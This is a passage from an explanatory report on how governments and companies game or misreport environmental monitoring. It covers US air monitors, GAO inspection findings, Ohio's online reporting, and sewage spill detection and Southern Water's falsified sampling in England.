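The strongest evidence of strategic timing comes from air monitors, and local governments are the main suspects. Under the Clean Air Act, states measure air pollution in their own counties, and EPA uses the results to decide which counties meet national standards. Counties that fail face stricter rules for factories and may lose federal money for roads.

Many monitors for particles such as soot run only once every six days, because daily operation costs about twice as much. EPA publishes the schedule a year in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. No natural cycle matches EPA's six-day schedule, so the air should have been equally clean on monitored and unmonitored days.

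Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to more than 7% when the county's pollution the previous month had been above the annual standard, and disappeared when it had been far below the standard.

Zou checked the result in places where nobody had a reason to time their pollution. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants that mostly followed the six-day schedule but had no legal standard to meet. At 490 sites where the monitor eventually closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor operated and vanished afterwards. Pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and barely changed on the others, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days without making up for it later.

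The monitors measured the air correctly, but on days that were cleaner than usual, so this is favourable sampling. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, so more frequent sampling may remove most of the problem.

It is less clear who was responsible. Factories in a large county would find it hard to coordinate, and they don't usually have last month's monitoring results. Local agencies have those results, and when they expect dirty air they can issue warnings that ask the public to drive less and save energy. Zou found they were 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day. But this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and may be able to adjust output from day to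 day.

### Monitors that stopped before the pollution arrived

A government can also avoid recording high pollution by not taking measurements when it expects high readings. The EPA typically allows each monitor to miss up to a quarter of its required samples in any three months, and it ignores the missing days when it calculates averages. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors were more likely to stop on days when local governments had warned of high pollution. The warnings show when officials expected high pollution, so the test doesn't require measurements of the actual pollution on those days.

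One study began with a pollution monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, New Jersey. The monitor stopped for 13 days in September 2013, around when officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge, causing huge traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The monitor stopped on September 6, three days before the lanes closed, so the timing alone is hard to interpret.

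The longer record, from 2007 to 2014, is more suspicious. The monitor normally recorded data on 88% of days, but that rate was 28 percentage points lower on days with a pollution alert. There were only 21 alerts, so the drop amounts to about six extra missing days in seven years.

Mu and colleagues then tested 1,359 monitors across the country. A conventional test would flag about 68 of them by chance. To allow for this, they compared each monitor's record with what would be expected if the alerts had fallen on random dates, and applied further checks to limit false alarms. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor in a county that had failed the air standards was 64% more likely to look suspicious than one elsewhere in the same state, which is consistent with officials trying to avoid penalties.

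EPA officials who saw the team's results offered the innocent explanation that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that this doesn't fit the data, because the monitors then missed the episode. The motive doesn't matter to someone who relies on the average, because dirty days are left out either way. Estimates from nearby monitors suggest that particle pollution was above the annual standard's level on 23% of the suspicious monitors' missing days. These estimates could fill only about 39% of the missing particle values, because many monitors had no others nearby.

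The officials also worried less about strategic behaviour by state and local governments than by companies. Mu and colleagues, who published the journal version of their study in 2026, consider this a mistake, and the results support them.

Chinese cities have found a way to influence air-monitoring stations run by outside companies. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines contracts between cities and the companies assigned to run their stations, and finds that air pollution drops clearly around the time these contracts are signed. This resembles the problem with Gujarat's auditors, whose income depended on the plants they measured.

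### What an inaccurate report can still show

The evidence of gaming is stronger for local governments than for American and Canadian firms, but this doesn't prove that firms are more honest. Zou had a fixed schedule, 13 years of satellite data and several groups of monitors where no gap should have appeared. Nobody has tested discharge reports under such good conditions. Even the better of the two Quebec tests, with its 9% margin of error, could easily have missed a gap of 7%. A test that averages over all plants will also find little if only those near their limits cheat, as Zou's county results suggest may happen.

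A report can be false and still be informative. Suppose a plant always reports 80% of what it discharges. If it reports 24, then 16, then 32, all three figures are wrong, but they correctly show that its discharge fell by a third and then doubled. A regulator that learned the ratio from a few backchecks could work out the true figures of 30, 20 and 40. If the plant instead reported 24 every month, whatever it discharged, the regulator could learn nothing about its discharge from the reports.

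Enforcement can change the share of their pollution that firms report. In Harford's model, better detection makes firms report more pollution even though they discharge the same amount. Quebec's mills reported lower discharges after inspections. Their true discharges fell by more than the reports show if inspections also made the mills more honest, and by less if inspections frightened them into hiding more. Greater honesty seems more likely, because inspections also led the mills to file more of the reports they had been leaving out.

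A change in a plant's figures is less trustworthy the more the plant would gain by inventing it. A reported rise from 30% to 40% of the limit is probably real, because it doesn't benefit the plant. A long run of results just below the limit is more doubtful. Auditors in Gujarat reported many such results for plants whose pollution was well above the limit.

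## What inspectors, laboratory tests and automated checks find

A statistical test can flag a suspicious report, but to find out whether the report is false, someone usually has to visit the plant, watch how the crew takes samples and compare the reported figures with the laboratory's records. GAO's *Environmental Enforcement* (1993) looked at how often American inspectors made such checks.

### What state inspectors skipped

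GAO sent questionnaires to the 39 states and territories that then ran the permit programme, and 38 replied. The questions about inspections covered major facilities (the larger or more hazardous ones) in the states' 1991 fiscal year. EPA's policy was to give each of these facilities at least a basic inspection every year, including a review of its sampling procedures.

In 21 of the 33 states that answered the question, inspectors reviewed sampling procedures only occasionally, seldom or never during basic inspections. In 14 of those 21, the same was true of sampling inspections, in which officials take their own samples. Officials in three of the 14 told GAO they couldn't check sampling procedures and still carry out as many inspections as EPA required. One said inspectors might never have reviewed the sampling at a few plants.

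In about a third of states, inspectors also didn't routinely trace reported figures back to laboratory records during basic inspections, although most of the regional inspectors GAO spoke to considered this the best way to detect fraud on a visit. Only three of the 38 states required fraud training for the inspectors who did this work. States did better on other checks. All 34 states that answered took their own samples or split samples with the plant at least occasionally during sampling inspections, and 28 of 38 often compared a plant's new reports with its old ones.

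These figures measure the controls on false reports, not how many reports were false. Weak controls make cheating easier, but a plant can report honestly even if nobody checks. The states were also describing their own inspections and had little reason to exaggerate their failings, so the controls may have been weaker than the states reported.

EPA officials generally believed that falsification was rare. But Maryland, one of the few states that inspected laboratories routinely, had completed or begun close to 30 fraud prosecutions since 1989, involving about 90 facilities. Maryland may have had unusually bad laboratories, but it seems more likely that other states were missing cases.

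### How much a few samples can prove

Even a perfect inspection can only confirm that a plant took the samples its permit required. EPA's quality-assurance staff wanted permit writers to use statistics, not their own judgement, to decide how many samples to require. For a badly polluted stream, regulators might want to be 99% certain of catching an exceedance, while 90% might be enough elsewhere.

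Suppose a plant breaks a daily limit on one day in ten (an invented figure), at random. If it samples on four days, it has about a 66% chance of finding no exceedance. It would need to sample on 22 days for a 90% chance of catching at least one, and on 44 days for a 99% chance.

The officials who ran the permit programme objected that statistical sampling plans would require more samples and cost more, but they admitted they had never compared the costs. The quality-assurance staff pointed out that plants with steady discharges might need fewer samples than they were taking. They also considered the lack of statistical sampling plans the biggest cause of misleading results, ahead of mistakes in collecting or analysing samples.

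GAO made ten recommendations and eventually marked all of them as implemented, although EPA had not fully done what at least two of them asked. GAO had asked for statistical sampling designs in new permits, but EPA's compliance office instead wrote a general plan for managing data quality. GAO had also asked EPA to require fraud training for state inspectors, but EPA covered fraud in its training materials without making the training compulsory. EPA did ask its regional managers to check every year that state inspectors were reviewing plants' sampling procedures.

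### Testing the laboratories

Each year, EPA requires major permit holders and some smaller ones to have their laboratories tested. An outside company prepares samples containing known amounts of various pollutants, and the laboratory measures them without being told the amounts. The company then grades each result "Acceptable" or "Not Acceptable" (EPA, *What steps do I take after the proficiency testing?*), and the laboratory passes the grades on to the plant. In a letter, EPA (2023) tells permit holders to follow up any failure.

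EPA used to prepare and grade the samples itself, but has since handed this work to private and public organisations to reduce its own burden. Some states certify laboratories themselves, which EPA accepts as a substitute for the national tests. According to EPA's *Discharge Monitoring Report-Quality Assurance Study Program*, 12 states were fully exempt from these tests in May 2024 and five partly exempt.

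According to GAO, the share of individual measurements that laboratories got right rose from 74% to 87% over the programme's first ten years. Some critics thought 87% was too low given that the laboratories knew which samples were tests and could give them to their best technicians. EPA officials agreed that disguised samples would be more realistic but thought they would cost too much.

The regional offices also disagreed about what counted as a bad score. One told states to watch or inspect any laboratory that got fewer than 80% of its analyses right for two or three years. Another, which had less money for inspections, mainly visited laboratories that scored 50% or lower and had a history of violations.

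The test measures a laboratory's skill, not its honesty, because a laboratory wants to get the right answer on a test sample. On an ordinary sample, the plant that pays for the analysis may prefer a low figure, and an overworked laboratory can save time by making up a result. The test also begins with a ready-made sample, so it can't detect a crew that dilutes the wastewater or samples only when pollution is low. Three members of an EPA committee on laboratory accreditation were concerned that some laboratories had cheated by sending their test samples to other laboratories and reporting the results as their own.

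The unannounced backchecks in Gujarat avoided most of these problems.

A failed test is therefore more informative than a pass. A laboratory that gets the wrong answer when trying its hardest will probably make mistakes on ordinary days too. A pass shows that the laboratory can measure the pollutant, so a wrong figure in a later report is less likely to come from incompetence.

### Violations that exist only in the database

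Errors can also enter the data after a plant reports it. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021), the source of the permit numbers given earlier, examined how well the national database matched the records it was supposed to contain.

EPA compared the database with a selection of inspection and enforcement files in 17 states. Only two states met its expectations for accuracy and completeness, and three had smaller problems. In the other 12, the share of data in the selected files that was complete and accurate ranged from zero to 66%.

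The plants' own discharge data had gaps too. In February 2021, discharge data was reaching the database for 99% of permits in Florida, compared with 5% in Wisconsin. Permit limits were missing for 51% of facilities in Minnesota, so nobody could use the database to check whether those plants had exceeded their limits.

Some errors made plants look worse than they were. If a state sent in a plant's report with a code that the database didn't recognise, the database rejected the report and listed the plant as having failed to report. Missing reports were the most common reason that plants were listed in "significant noncompliance", EPA's category for the most serious violations, so the list included plants that had done nothing wrong. It could also omit plants that had exceeded their pollution limits.

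This made it hard for EPA to judge its progress. The agency wanted to halve the share of individually permitted plants in significant noncompliance by the end of fiscal year 2022. It first put the starting rate at 24%, then raised it to 29.4% after correcting some of the data. The quarterly rate, which EPA calculates separately, later fell from 20.3% to 16.4%, but GAO couldn't tell whether plants were complying better or states were sending better data.

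GAO recommended that EPA check a random sample of files so that it could estimate the error rate for all of them. It also recommended that EPA make a plan for assessing the discharge data. By December 2024, according to GAO, EPA had published clearer warnings about the data's limitations and built an internal dashboard on accuracy, but it was still working on the method for choosing files at random.

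Such a check would show how well the database matches the files, but not whether the files are true. If a plant reports a false figure and the state copies it correctly, the record counts as accurate.

### Automatic checks in Ohio

Ohio's online reporting system checked every report and sent automatic warning emails. To study the effect of these checks, Gray and fellow economists compared almost 1,600 facilities in Ohio with just over 800 in Indiana, which had no compulsory online system, using data from 2005 to 2012.

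Before the change, about 70% of Ohio's discharge data arrived on forms that plants filled out in an awkward computer program and emailed to the state. The rest came on paper and was often illegible or incomplete. Ohio introduced the new system one district at a time over five months, starting in November 2007. By September 2008, 83% of facilities were using it.

Gray and colleagues used the change in Indiana to estimate what would have happened in Ohio without the new system. If the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any difference between their changes is the system's effect.

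| | Ohio, 2005 | Ohio, 2012 | Indiana, 2005 | Indiana, 2012 | Estimated effect in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required reports filed in full | 66.0% | 74.9% | 89.0% | 85.3% | +7 points |
| Filed reports showing a violation | 2.7% | 2.2% | 6.6% | 3.3% | +1 point |
| Suspended solids, as a share of the limit | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| Oxygen demand, as a share of the limit | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.075 |

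(The estimates use every month of data and adjust for differences between plants, so they don't equal the differences between the 2005 and 2012 columns.)

The estimate for complete reports is the most reliable. It was close to 7 points in every main version of the analysis and far too large to be due to chance.

Ohio's violation rate was lower in 2012 than in 2005, and the "increase" of 1 point means that it fell by less than Indiana's. Indiana started with a much higher rate and had more room to improve, so part of the difference may be due to something that happened in Indiana. When Gray and colleagues measured only whether a plant had any violation in a given month, the effect was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

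The fall in suspended solids appeared in every main version of the analysis, but the fall in oxygen demand was weaker and sometimes indistinguishable from chance. Average oxygen demand fell by the same amount in both states between 2005 and 2012, so the estimate of its fall depends heavily on the years in between.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in reported discharges was a fall in actual pollution. The plants measured and reported these discharges themselves, and the automatic check sent an email only when a reported value was over the limit. Typing 120 instead of 12 would trigger an email, but typing 12 instead of 120 would not. Correcting only the high mistakes lowers the average reported discharge even if the plant releases as much as before. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of fewer errors from that of better compliance.

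The data contained some very large errors. In the figures for the weight of pollution, one plant appeared to be discharging more than 488,000 times its limit for oxygen demand. Gray and colleagues instead used concentrations, which had far fewer implausible values.

The comparison covers only two states, so anything else that changed in Ohio around 2008 could also have affected the results. The recession may have hit the Ohio facilities harder, since 10% of them are factories, compared with only 3% of those in Indiana. But the effects on complete reports and violations were larger at publicly owned plants, mostly sewage works, than at other facilities, and a manufacturing slump would not easily explain that difference. The two states also showed no clear difference in trend before the change.

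The improvement in reporting of suspended solids came mainly from minor facilities, where complete reporting rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 4 at major facilities. Regulators already watched the major facilities closely, so a check on every report probably made less difference there.

### Why more reported violations can be good news

Suppose a group of plants owes the state 1,000 reports a month, 30 of which should show a violation. The plants file only 660 reports, and 12 of these show a violation, a rate of 1.8%. The state then makes filing easier. The plants now file 750 reports, 18 of which show a violation. The reported rate has risen to 2.4%, even though true violations have fallen from 30 to 27.

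This works only if violations were more common in the missing reports than in the filed ones. That is plausible, because a plant too disorganised to file a report may also run its treatment tanks badly.

Another explanation, suggested by Gray and colleagues, is that Ohio's inspectors chose their targets better. The state carried out roughly 1,000 inspections in most years before and after the change, but directed relatively more of them at plants that had reported many violations the year before. Better data made those plants easier to find, and the new system freed up staff. One official went from spending more than 40 hours a week answering permit holders' questions to spending only ten. Helland's study of paper mills suggests that inspecting these plants more often could have led them to report more violations. However, Ohio didn't clearly direct more penalties and other enforcement actions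 at them.

Better-targeted inspections could find many more violations. Gray and colleagues cite Hino and co-authors (2018), who used a machine-learning model to predict which facilities would fail a Clean Water Act inspection. Sending inspectors to the riskiest ones would raise the number of violations detected sevenfold, or about twofold under realistic limits on states' budgets and schedules, even if pollution did not rise.

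The Ohio results also provide some evidence that not many plants responded to the warning emails by replacing bad figures with false ones, since reported violations didn't fall relative to Indiana's. Gray and colleagues think the threat of prison made deliberate misreporting unlikely in either state, but they didn't test this.

Better reporting can raise or lower a measured violation rate, depending partly on how the regulator treats missing reports. Ohio's violation rate in the study covers only the reports that plants filed, so a badly run plant that starts filing can raise it. EPA's national measure can count a missing report as serious noncompliance, so the same plant can lower that rate by filing.

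## How many spills and violations go unreported

A regulator can see when a monthly discharge report is missing because it has a due date, but spill reports follow no schedule. If a pump fails at night and nobody tells the regulator, the record for that night looks the same as if nothing had gone wrong. Someone has to estimate the total number of spills to find out how many go unreported.

### An unknown total

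Nobody knows what share of spills companies report, because nobody knows how many spills happen. The total includes spills that went unnoticed or that nobody admitted.

Unreported spills can be estimated using a second source that doesn't depend on the companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies report 800 spills in a year. Inspectors visit sites at random times and find 100 spills, of which the companies had reported 60. If those 100 spills are typical, companies report about 60% of spills, and the true total is about 1,330. This estimate will be too low if inspectors and companies tend to find the same spills, because the overlap then overstates the share that companies report. For example, both will notice a burst pipe in a town centre but may miss a slow leak into a remote stream.

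Public complaints are another source, though they cover only spills that people can see or smell. Researchers can also use data from instruments that companies installed for other purposes, such as the meter that records how much treated water leaves a sewage works.

### Two sewage works in England

Hammond, Suttie and colleagues used those meters to look for spills at two sewage works owned by the same unnamed company, one serving about 7,600 people and the other about 47,000 (*Detection of untreated sewage discharges to watercourses using machine learning*, 2021).

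Many English sewers carry rainwater as well as sewage. In heavy rain, a treatment works diverts the excess into storm tanks, which overflow into the river when full. The permit allows the overflow only while the works is treating at least a set minimum flow.

On a normal day, the flow of treated water is low overnight and peaks in the morning and evening. During a spill, this pattern flattens. Both works also had monitors that recorded when the storm tanks started and stopped overflowing, but the company considered the monitors' data reliable only from December 2018.

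Hammond and colleagues used 917 days of flow data, from then until March 2020, to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort cases. Each day had 96 readings, one every 15 minutes. They labelled as spill days the 214 days on which the monitors had recorded at least three hours of overflow. They tried 20 versions of the program and classed a day as a spill day only if the best three agreed that it was one.

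They then ran the classifier on 7,160 days between 2009 and 2018 for which the company had reported no spill. It flagged 926 of them, or 13%.

### What the error rates do to the 926 days

The classifier made some mistakes even on the days used to train it. If it made them at the same rate on the earlier days, the true number of spill days was about 760.

| | Smaller works | Larger works |
|---|---|---|
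| Spill days correctly flagged in training | 91% | 98% |
| Normal days correctly passed in training | 95% | 98% |
| Earlier days flagged | 640 | 286 |
| Probable false alarms | 150 | 70 |
| Probable missed spill days | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated spill days | 540 | 220 |

(The last three rows are rounded calculations from the published figures.)

False alarms outnumber missed spills because most days are normal. At the smaller works, a 5% error rate on about 3,000 normal days produces about 150 false alarms.

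A classifier usually does better on its training data than on new data, so 760 may still be too high. The only test against monitor data from outside the training period covered 87 days at the larger works, and the classifier agreed with the monitors 93% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 7% of normal days there, about 250 of the 286 days it flagged would be false alarms. That seems unlikely, because this rate would produce about 25 false alarms every year, and the classifier flagged only six days at this works in 2011 and four in 2015. But false alarms could be more common in wet years.

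Other alarms at the two works supported 455 of the flagged days. The evidence is fairly convincing for the 327 days at the smaller works but less so for the 128 at the larger works, because one of the two alarms there agreed with the spill monitors no more often than chance would predict. The lack of an alarm on the remaining days is weak evidence against a spill, since the company installed the more reliable type of alarm only shortly before the monitors. That type supported every flagged day for which it had data. The alarms also sent messages to the company's control centre, so the company had evidence of many of these spills at the time.

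### Unreported and unlawful spills

Before the monitors were installed, a works didn't have to report a spill caused by exceptional rain. Some of the 926 days therefore probably involved lawful spills that the company had no duty to report, rather than concealed violations.

Other spills probably broke the rules, because the smaller works typically spilled while treating less than the required minimum. Of the 274 separate spills its monitor recorded between 2018 and 2020, 141 began when the flow of treated water was below 80% of that minimum.

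By contrast, the larger works spilled on days with little or no rain, probably because groundwater was leaking into the sewers. The Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, doesn't permit spills caused by groundwater. The classifier detected an almost continuous spill there of about 60 days in the winter of 2013–14, and on more than 20 of those days less than 2 millimetres of rain fell. A member of the public reported sewage fungus in the water twice before the agency visited. The agency found the fungus along 1.5 kilometres of the watercourse but did not prosecute.

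These results can't be scaled up to all of England's roughly 3,800 sewage works. Hammond and colleagues chose the two works partly because flow data were available, and a classifier trained at one performed poorly at the other. The team disclosed in the paper that one member chairs a group that campaigns against sewage pollution.

### The share that companies report themselves

According to the Environment Agency's *Water and sewerage companies in England* (2025), water companies themselves reported 85% of recorded pollution incidents in 2024, the highest share since the agency began its yearly assessments in 2011.

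| Year | Recorded incidents | Share reported by companies | Reported by companies | Reported by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,883 | 77% | 1,450 | 430 |
| 2022 | 2,026 | 82% | 1,660 | 365 |
| 2023 | 2,174 | 84% | 1,825 | 350 |
| 2024 | 2,801 | 85% | 2,380 | 420 |

(The last two columns are approximate, because they come from rounded percentages.)

The agency expected companies to report at least 80% of incidents by 2025, and more than 90% of those at treatment works and pumping stations, which normally have alarms or staff. Companies reached 92% at those sites in 2024. Self-reporting remains one of the measures in the assessment for 2025, as the Environment Agency's *Anglian Water EPA data report 2025* (2026) shows. (EPA in that title stands for Environmental Performance Assessment.)

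The percentage leaves out every incident that nobody reported. Suppose there are 1,000 spills, of which a company reports 400 and outsiders report another 70. The company's score is 85%, although it reported only 40% of its spills. If outsiders stopped looking, its score would rise to 100%. A high score is reassuring only if outsiders are looking hard. A low score is more informative because it shows that outsiders often reported spills when the company had not.

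The measure also gives companies the most reason to report spills that other people would have found. If a company has reported 85 of its 100 recorded incidents, reporting one more that nobody else would have noticed raises its score only from 85% to 85.1%. It also adds an incident to the company's total, which can cost it money under the rules of Ofwat, the economic regulator. If a neighbour was going to report the spill anyway, the company loses nothing by reporting it first.

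### More pollution or better detection

Recorded incidents rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, and serious ones rose from 47 to 75. The agency blames a wet year, poor maintenance and underinvestment, but also thinks more monitoring and inspection revealed more failures.

Some of the figures fit that last explanation. All of the increase since 2021 came from companies' own reports, while the number of incidents reported by others hardly changed. A separate Environment Agency report, also titled *Water and sewerage companies in England* (2025), breaks down incidents from 2016 to 2024 by type of site. Incidents at treatment works rose from 262 to 647 and those at pumping stations from 361 to 693, but those from foul sewers rose only from 811 to 865. Alarms and staff are most likely to notice problems at treatment works and pumping stations. Ageing equipment could produce the same pattern, though.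 Southern Water's total jumped from 188 in 2018 to 458 in 2019, the year Ofwat proposed to penalise it. Such a sudden rise looks more like better reporting than deteriorating equipment.

Duncan (2025) points out in a Rivers Trust statement, *Rise in serious pollution incidents shows once again why rivers need regulators*, that if inspections do explain the rise in serious incidents, many must have gone undetected for years. The Environment Agency's *our response to media coverage on incident attendance* (2025) reports that the agency carried out more than 4,600 inspections of water companies in 2024–25 and was on track for 10,000 the following year. Its staff give priority to serious and significant incidents but are also attending more minor ones. When no officer visits, the agency has to rely more on the company's account of how bad the incident was.

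Comparisons with earlier years may soon become harder. The Environment Agency (2025) issued new guidance on how it records incidents and what it expects companies to report from the beginning of 2026. The guidance also covers incidents that other people report. A sharp change in the 2026 figures could come partly from the new rules.

*Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026), from the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, calls for "robust third-party verification" of companies' data. It also calls for the regulator to track the combined effect of frequent minor incidents.

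### Late notices

Automatic monitors leave companies less choice about whether to report a spill, but a notice can still arrive too late to be useful. A law that took effect in 2025 requires English water companies to report discharges from storm overflows within 60 minutes so that swimmers and others can avoid the water.

Companies missed that deadline for more than 50,000 discharges in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis by the campaign group Surfers Against Sewage. Yorkshire Water accounted for more than 13,000 of them (Heath, 2026, *England’s water companies in the first half of 2026 have failed to...*). More than 4,000 of the late notices concerned official bathing waters.

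A late notice, unlike a missing one, still puts the discharge on record. The figure of 50,000 late notices is also hard to judge without the total number sent. It would be half of 100,000 notices but only a tenth of 500,000.

The same analysis counted 7,450 spills on dry days, lasting at least 70,400 hours in total, or more than nine hours each on average. Companies are allowed to use storm overflows only during heavy rain, so these spills look unlawful. Surfers Against Sewage obtained the figures through freedom of information requests. They show that automatic monitoring can put damaging information on record, but not how many spills the monitors missed.

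### What companies found when they measured

Neither works recorded how much sewage it sent for treatment, so Hammond and colleagues had to use the flow of treated water leaving each one. The permits set a minimum for the flow of sewage to treatment but didn't require anyone to measure it, so a works could break the rule for years without recording a figure that showed it.

The Environment Agency then required companies to install new monitors and manage this flow better. Companies told the agency that they might be breaching their permits, and in November 2021 the agency and Ofwat announced major investigations. The Environment Agency (2022) described its investigation as criminal and said it covered more than 2,200 sewage works, for which companies had supplied about 140 million pieces of flow data. It also asked for detailed data on more than 1,300 frequently spilling storm overflows elsewhere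 in the sewer network.

The earlier lack of reported breaches was weak evidence that companies were treating enough sewage, because nobody had been measuring. The companies' admissions don't prove that they were unusually honest either. Once the monitors were in place, the regulator could ask for the readings, which made hiding a breach much riskier.

How regulators treat these companies may affect what others admit later. Ofwat investigated the industry's wastewater networks and found that Severn Trent had broken the rules, but did not fine the company and credited it with taking "genuine accountability", according to the Morning Star's *Severn Trent avoids fine for wastewater failures after taking ‘accountability’*. This resembles the lower penalty for confessing in Kaplow and Shavell's model, although a company can't count on leniency if the regulator decides only afterwards.

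### American firms that turn themselves in

Under its 1995 disclosure policy, the US EPA promises lower penalties to facilities that report their own violations. Nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), but nobody knows how many facilities found a violation and did not report it.

Earlier studies cited by Toffel and Short suggest that firms report their own violations when they expect to get caught. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled out their industry for attention. In one letter, EPA urged small steel mills to report their violations before the agency and the states stepped up inspections. This fits the theoretical prediction that firms mostly hide the violations that inspectors are least likely to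 find.

Toffel and Short then used Clean Air Act inspection records to study what happened after a disclosure. They compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industries that had the same number of inspections, number of violations and enforcement record in each of the previous two years.

After disclosing violations, facilities received 21% fewer inspections a year than the comparison group. The reduction was 27% for facilities with no recent violations, but Toffel and Short found no evidence of a reduction for those with worse records. EPA had not promised fewer inspections. If disclosure does lead to fewer inspections, firms have a motive to admit only their milder violations, as Pfaff and Sanchirico warned.

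The facilities' records also improved. Toffel and Short write that inspections in the matched group became more than twice as likely to find no violations. This must refer to the odds, because about 85% of all inspections in their data found no violations, and that share can't double. Doubling the odds would raise a share of 85% to about 92%.

It isn't clear that the facilities became cleaner. Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may be more lenient towards a firm that has cooperated and cite it for fewer violations, even if nothing at the plant has changed. Independent measurements of pollution would help settle the question, but the study relies on inspectors' records.

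### Immunity and secret audits

Many states have tried to encourage firms to audit themselves. Some grant immunity from penalties for violations that a firm finds this way. Others have "audit privilege" laws, which let a firm keep the results secret as long as it corrects the violations. Gray and colleagues summarise two studies of how such audits affect compliance.

Evans and co-authors (2011) studied compliance with hazardous-waste law among manufacturers in Michigan, which grants immunity. Larger facilities and those under stricter rules were more likely to audit themselves, while those with a history of violations were less likely to. The audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance.

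This need not contradict the improvement that Toffel and Short found, because the two studies examined different behaviour. A firm can carry out an audit and tell nobody what it found, whereas the firms in Toffel and Short's study had admitted a violation and promised to correct it, often after attention from regulators.

Khanna and Widyawati (2011) studied large American companies' compliance with the Clean Air Act. Companies with worse records were again less likely to audit themselves. Facilities in states with immunity laws complied about as well as those elsewhere. In states that let firms keep their audits secret, compliance was worse in the short run, although those laws were meant to improve it.

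Both studies used statistical methods to account for firms' choice of whether to audit, but states also choose whether to pass these laws. A state that lets firms keep audits secret may be more lenient towards industry in other ways, which could explain some of the lower compliance. The finding on immunity may also hide the difference Guerrero and Innes found between limited and sweeping immunity.

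## Proven falsification and who exposed it

Statistics can suggest that firms misreport their pollution, but they rarely show how. Court cases and regulators' decisions can show this, because investigators get to read the firm's emails and site diaries. Southern Water, which treats sewage along much of England's south-east coast, is one of the best-documented cases.

### How a missing sample became a pass

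English water companies have tested their own treated wastewater since 2009, when the Environment Agency handed them the job under a scheme called operator self-monitoring. About 300 of Southern Water's 365 treatment works had permits with numerical limits. Southern sampled and tested the discharge at these works and reported the results to the agency.

Sometimes a sampler arrives at a works and finds no discharge to sample. A works that serves a small village may discharge almost no water outside the morning and evening peaks, and maintenance can interrupt the flow at any works. The agency's guidance counted such a "no-flow event" as a pass and did not require anyone to return on another day. A separate sampling programme, based on a European directive, required companies to reschedule the sample.

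The difference matters most to a works that is close to failing. Suppose a works is sampled 12 times a year and fails if three samples exceed the limit, and two have exceeded it by September. If the manager stops the flow on the remaining sampling days, the works can't fail. Under the European programme, stopping the flow would only have delayed the next test.

Southern's staff used this loophole for years, according to Ofwat's final decision (2019). They worked out when the next samples were due, partly from lists that colleagues passed around, and made sure that no treated wastewater was available to sample. Some took wastewater by tanker to another works, while others pumped the treated water back through the plant. Senior managers knew about the practice or took part in it, and some employees felt pressure from them to take part too.

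### What 170 blocked samples hid

Southern later reviewed all 584 no-flow events it recorded from 2010 to 2017, comparing them with tanker records, sampling data and automatic readings from the works. It rated 99 as very likely artificial and another 71 as probably artificial. For the other 414, it found either little evidence of manipulation or a good explanation for the lack of flow. The company rated the events itself, although outside consultants checked its method.

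| Year | Works that Southern reported as failing | Failing works after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 10 | 10 |
| 2012–13 | 7 | 7 |
| 2013–14 | 5 | 12 |
| 2014–15 | 3 | 6 |
| 2015–16 | 2 | 6 |
| 2016–17 | 2 | 3 |
| 2017–18 | 2 | 4 |

(The corrected figures count both the 99 and the 71 as artificial.)

From 2013–14 onwards, Southern reported 14 failures when there had probably been 31. In July 2016 it announced that 99.3% of its works had met their standards, the best result in its history. The corrected figure of 98% is still high, but it means that three times as many works had failed as Southern had reported.

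This took few blocked samples. If each of Southern's 300 works had 12 samples a year, which is only a guess, the 170 suspicious events would be about 0.6% of all samples over the eight years. The results Southern did report could all have been accurate, so statistical tests would probably have missed the scheme.

Southern's records also had faults that look accidental. By January 2019 a wider internal review had found 991 problems at 245 works, including 182 with monitoring equipment and 147 with signage, such as illegible labels at sampling points. Consultants judged that the company's spill figures for 2016 and 2017 could be wrong by as much as 25%. When Southern reanalysed old spill data for several works, it found signs of both underreporting and overreporting.

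### A request for documents

The Environment Agency was the first to suspect a problem. In December 2016 it told Ofwat that it was investigating the compliance data Southern had supplied. Ofwat opened its own investigation, and in June 2017 it used its legal powers to demand board papers, minutes and other documents about the treatment works.

Southern had to retrieve archived emails to answer this request. It found the blocked samples in November 2017 while collecting the material. It hired lawyers, who searched about three million emails and attachments for terms such as "no flow" and "next sample". Ofwat learned of the problem in March 2018.

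Southern deserves some credit for investigating and then restating its figures, but by then it had run the sampling scheme for almost nine years. It found the emails only because a regulator had demanded documents. Staff in the wastewater division had discussed the methods openly. Ofwat criticised the board for failing to check that the company had systems to catch such problems.

### What the falsification cost Southern

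Ofwat and Southern agreed on a package worth about £126 million. Southern paid a £3 million fine and was to return £122.9 million to customers through lower bills over five years. Ofwat valued the underlying penalty at £37.7 million before converting most of it into rebates, and said this penalty was the largest it had ever imposed relative to a company's size.

However, £91.2 million of the package only replaced the penalties for poor performance that Southern would have paid if it had reported honestly, adjusted for the delay. The other £34.7 million was extra. Honesty would therefore have cost Southern £91.2 million, and getting caught cost it £125.9 million. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, honesty was cheaper only if the chance of detection was above 72%. Even if Ofwat had imposed the largest penalty the law allowed, about £56 million, that threshold would have fallen only to about 62%.

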